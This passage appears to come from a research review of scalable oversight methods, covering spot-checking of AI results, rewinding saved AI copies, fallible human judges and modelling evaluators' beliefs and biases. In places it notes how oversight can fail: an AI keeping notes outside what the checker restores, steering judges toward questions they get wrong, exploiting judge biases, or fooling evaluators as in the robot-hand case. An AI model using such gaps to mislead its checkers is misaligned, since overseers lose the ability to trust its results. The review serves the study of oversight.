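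Robustness makes such a computation cheap to check, even with only one AI system and no honest opponent. The AI reports the human answers on which its result depends. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the reported answers must be false. A checker who asks a person *n* of these questions at random will miss every false answer with probability at most

(1 − ε)*ⁿ*.

When ε is 1%, 300 questions give a 95% chance of catching a false answer, whether the computation uses ten thousand answers or ten million. (The full method also has to check that the AI asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.)

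Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If a result depends on every answer being right, the checker may have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes. They suggest that developers could often achieve it by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random errors, but much less with errors in the worst places. Suppose an argument needs the right answer to each of 100 questions, and developers ask each one 11 times. Six wrong answers to the same question, or 0.55% of the 1,100 answers, are enough to change the result. If they ask each question 101 times, 51 wrong answers are enough, or 0.50%. More repetition can't make this argument survive errors in 1% of answers, but separate routes to the conclusion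 might.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use saved copies of the AI, much like Cliff, to reduce the work these checks take. The checker asks about one part of a long computation, restores the AI to its earlier state, and asks about another part. The AI doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

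The experiment tested the method on computations with up to 67 million questions. The method asked only about 76 of them, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Random checks can give that much certainty with so few questions only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so these computations must have been extremely robust to wrong answers. An image classifier stood in for the human judge, and its answers counted as correct by definition, so the experiment didn't test whether the method survives a mistaken judge.

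Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the earlier theory generally treats human judgements as correct by definition. In their model, a person checks parts of an AI's argument and may make mistakes. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

Suppose a correctly done check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, but people get 5% of checks wrong. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time, while a true claim passes 95% of the time if the AI always answers adequately.

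| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

Adding checks keeps out more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The guarantee doesn't require errors on different checks to be independent, but people's error rate must stay within the 5% limit on every check, whatever the AI has already said. If the AI can lead people to a question they nearly always get wrong, the limit doesn't hold. Zhang and colleagues leave users of the method to justify the limit, so the method doesn't solve the problem of finding ε.

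### Modelling the judge's mistakes

A single number such as ε doesn't explain why people make mistakes. In another comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued for a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda asked whether any error would still count as random under a detailed enough model.

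Li and colleagues show mathematically that their debate rules are close to the best possible among rules that use people only as a source of answers. They conclude that debate theory can make further progress only if it stops treating human judgement as a black box.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what a person believes the AI has done. In an early experiment it mentions, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as a reward for grasping.

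They work through a similar case with computer code. In a simplified version, suppose a reviewer gives working code 4 points and subtracts 10 for a security hole. She misses the hole in program A and gives it 4. Developers can't learn her view of security holes from this rating, and could even infer that she likes them. She then notices a hole in program B, which also works, and gives it −6. If developers know what she believed about each program, they can work out that she subtracts 10 points for a hole and that program A should also have received −6.

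To correct the rating of program A, developers need to know the rater's beliefs. If they thought she had noticed the hole in the program, the rating would suggest that she considers holes harmless. They also need some other way to detect the hole.

Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of a person's beliefs is unrealistic, since nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. They prove that a broader model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves only one interpretation of the ratings. They suggest building this broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

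Even well-known biases are hard to correct by the right amount. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues estimated that anchoring moved verdicts by 9.2 percentage points towards the side that used it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4. None of the four biases they tested had a statistically significant effect by itself, although the combined effect was significant. A correction based on these estimates could easily be much too large or too small, and debaters in training could still exploit any bias that the model left out.

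Dearnaley suggests that AI systems could research human errors, including errors in the feedback people give about their own values. He accepts that an AI would already have to be close enough to aligned to want to do this research well. He thinks debate might help developers check whether an AI is that close, but the judges could still make the errors the AI is supposed to find.
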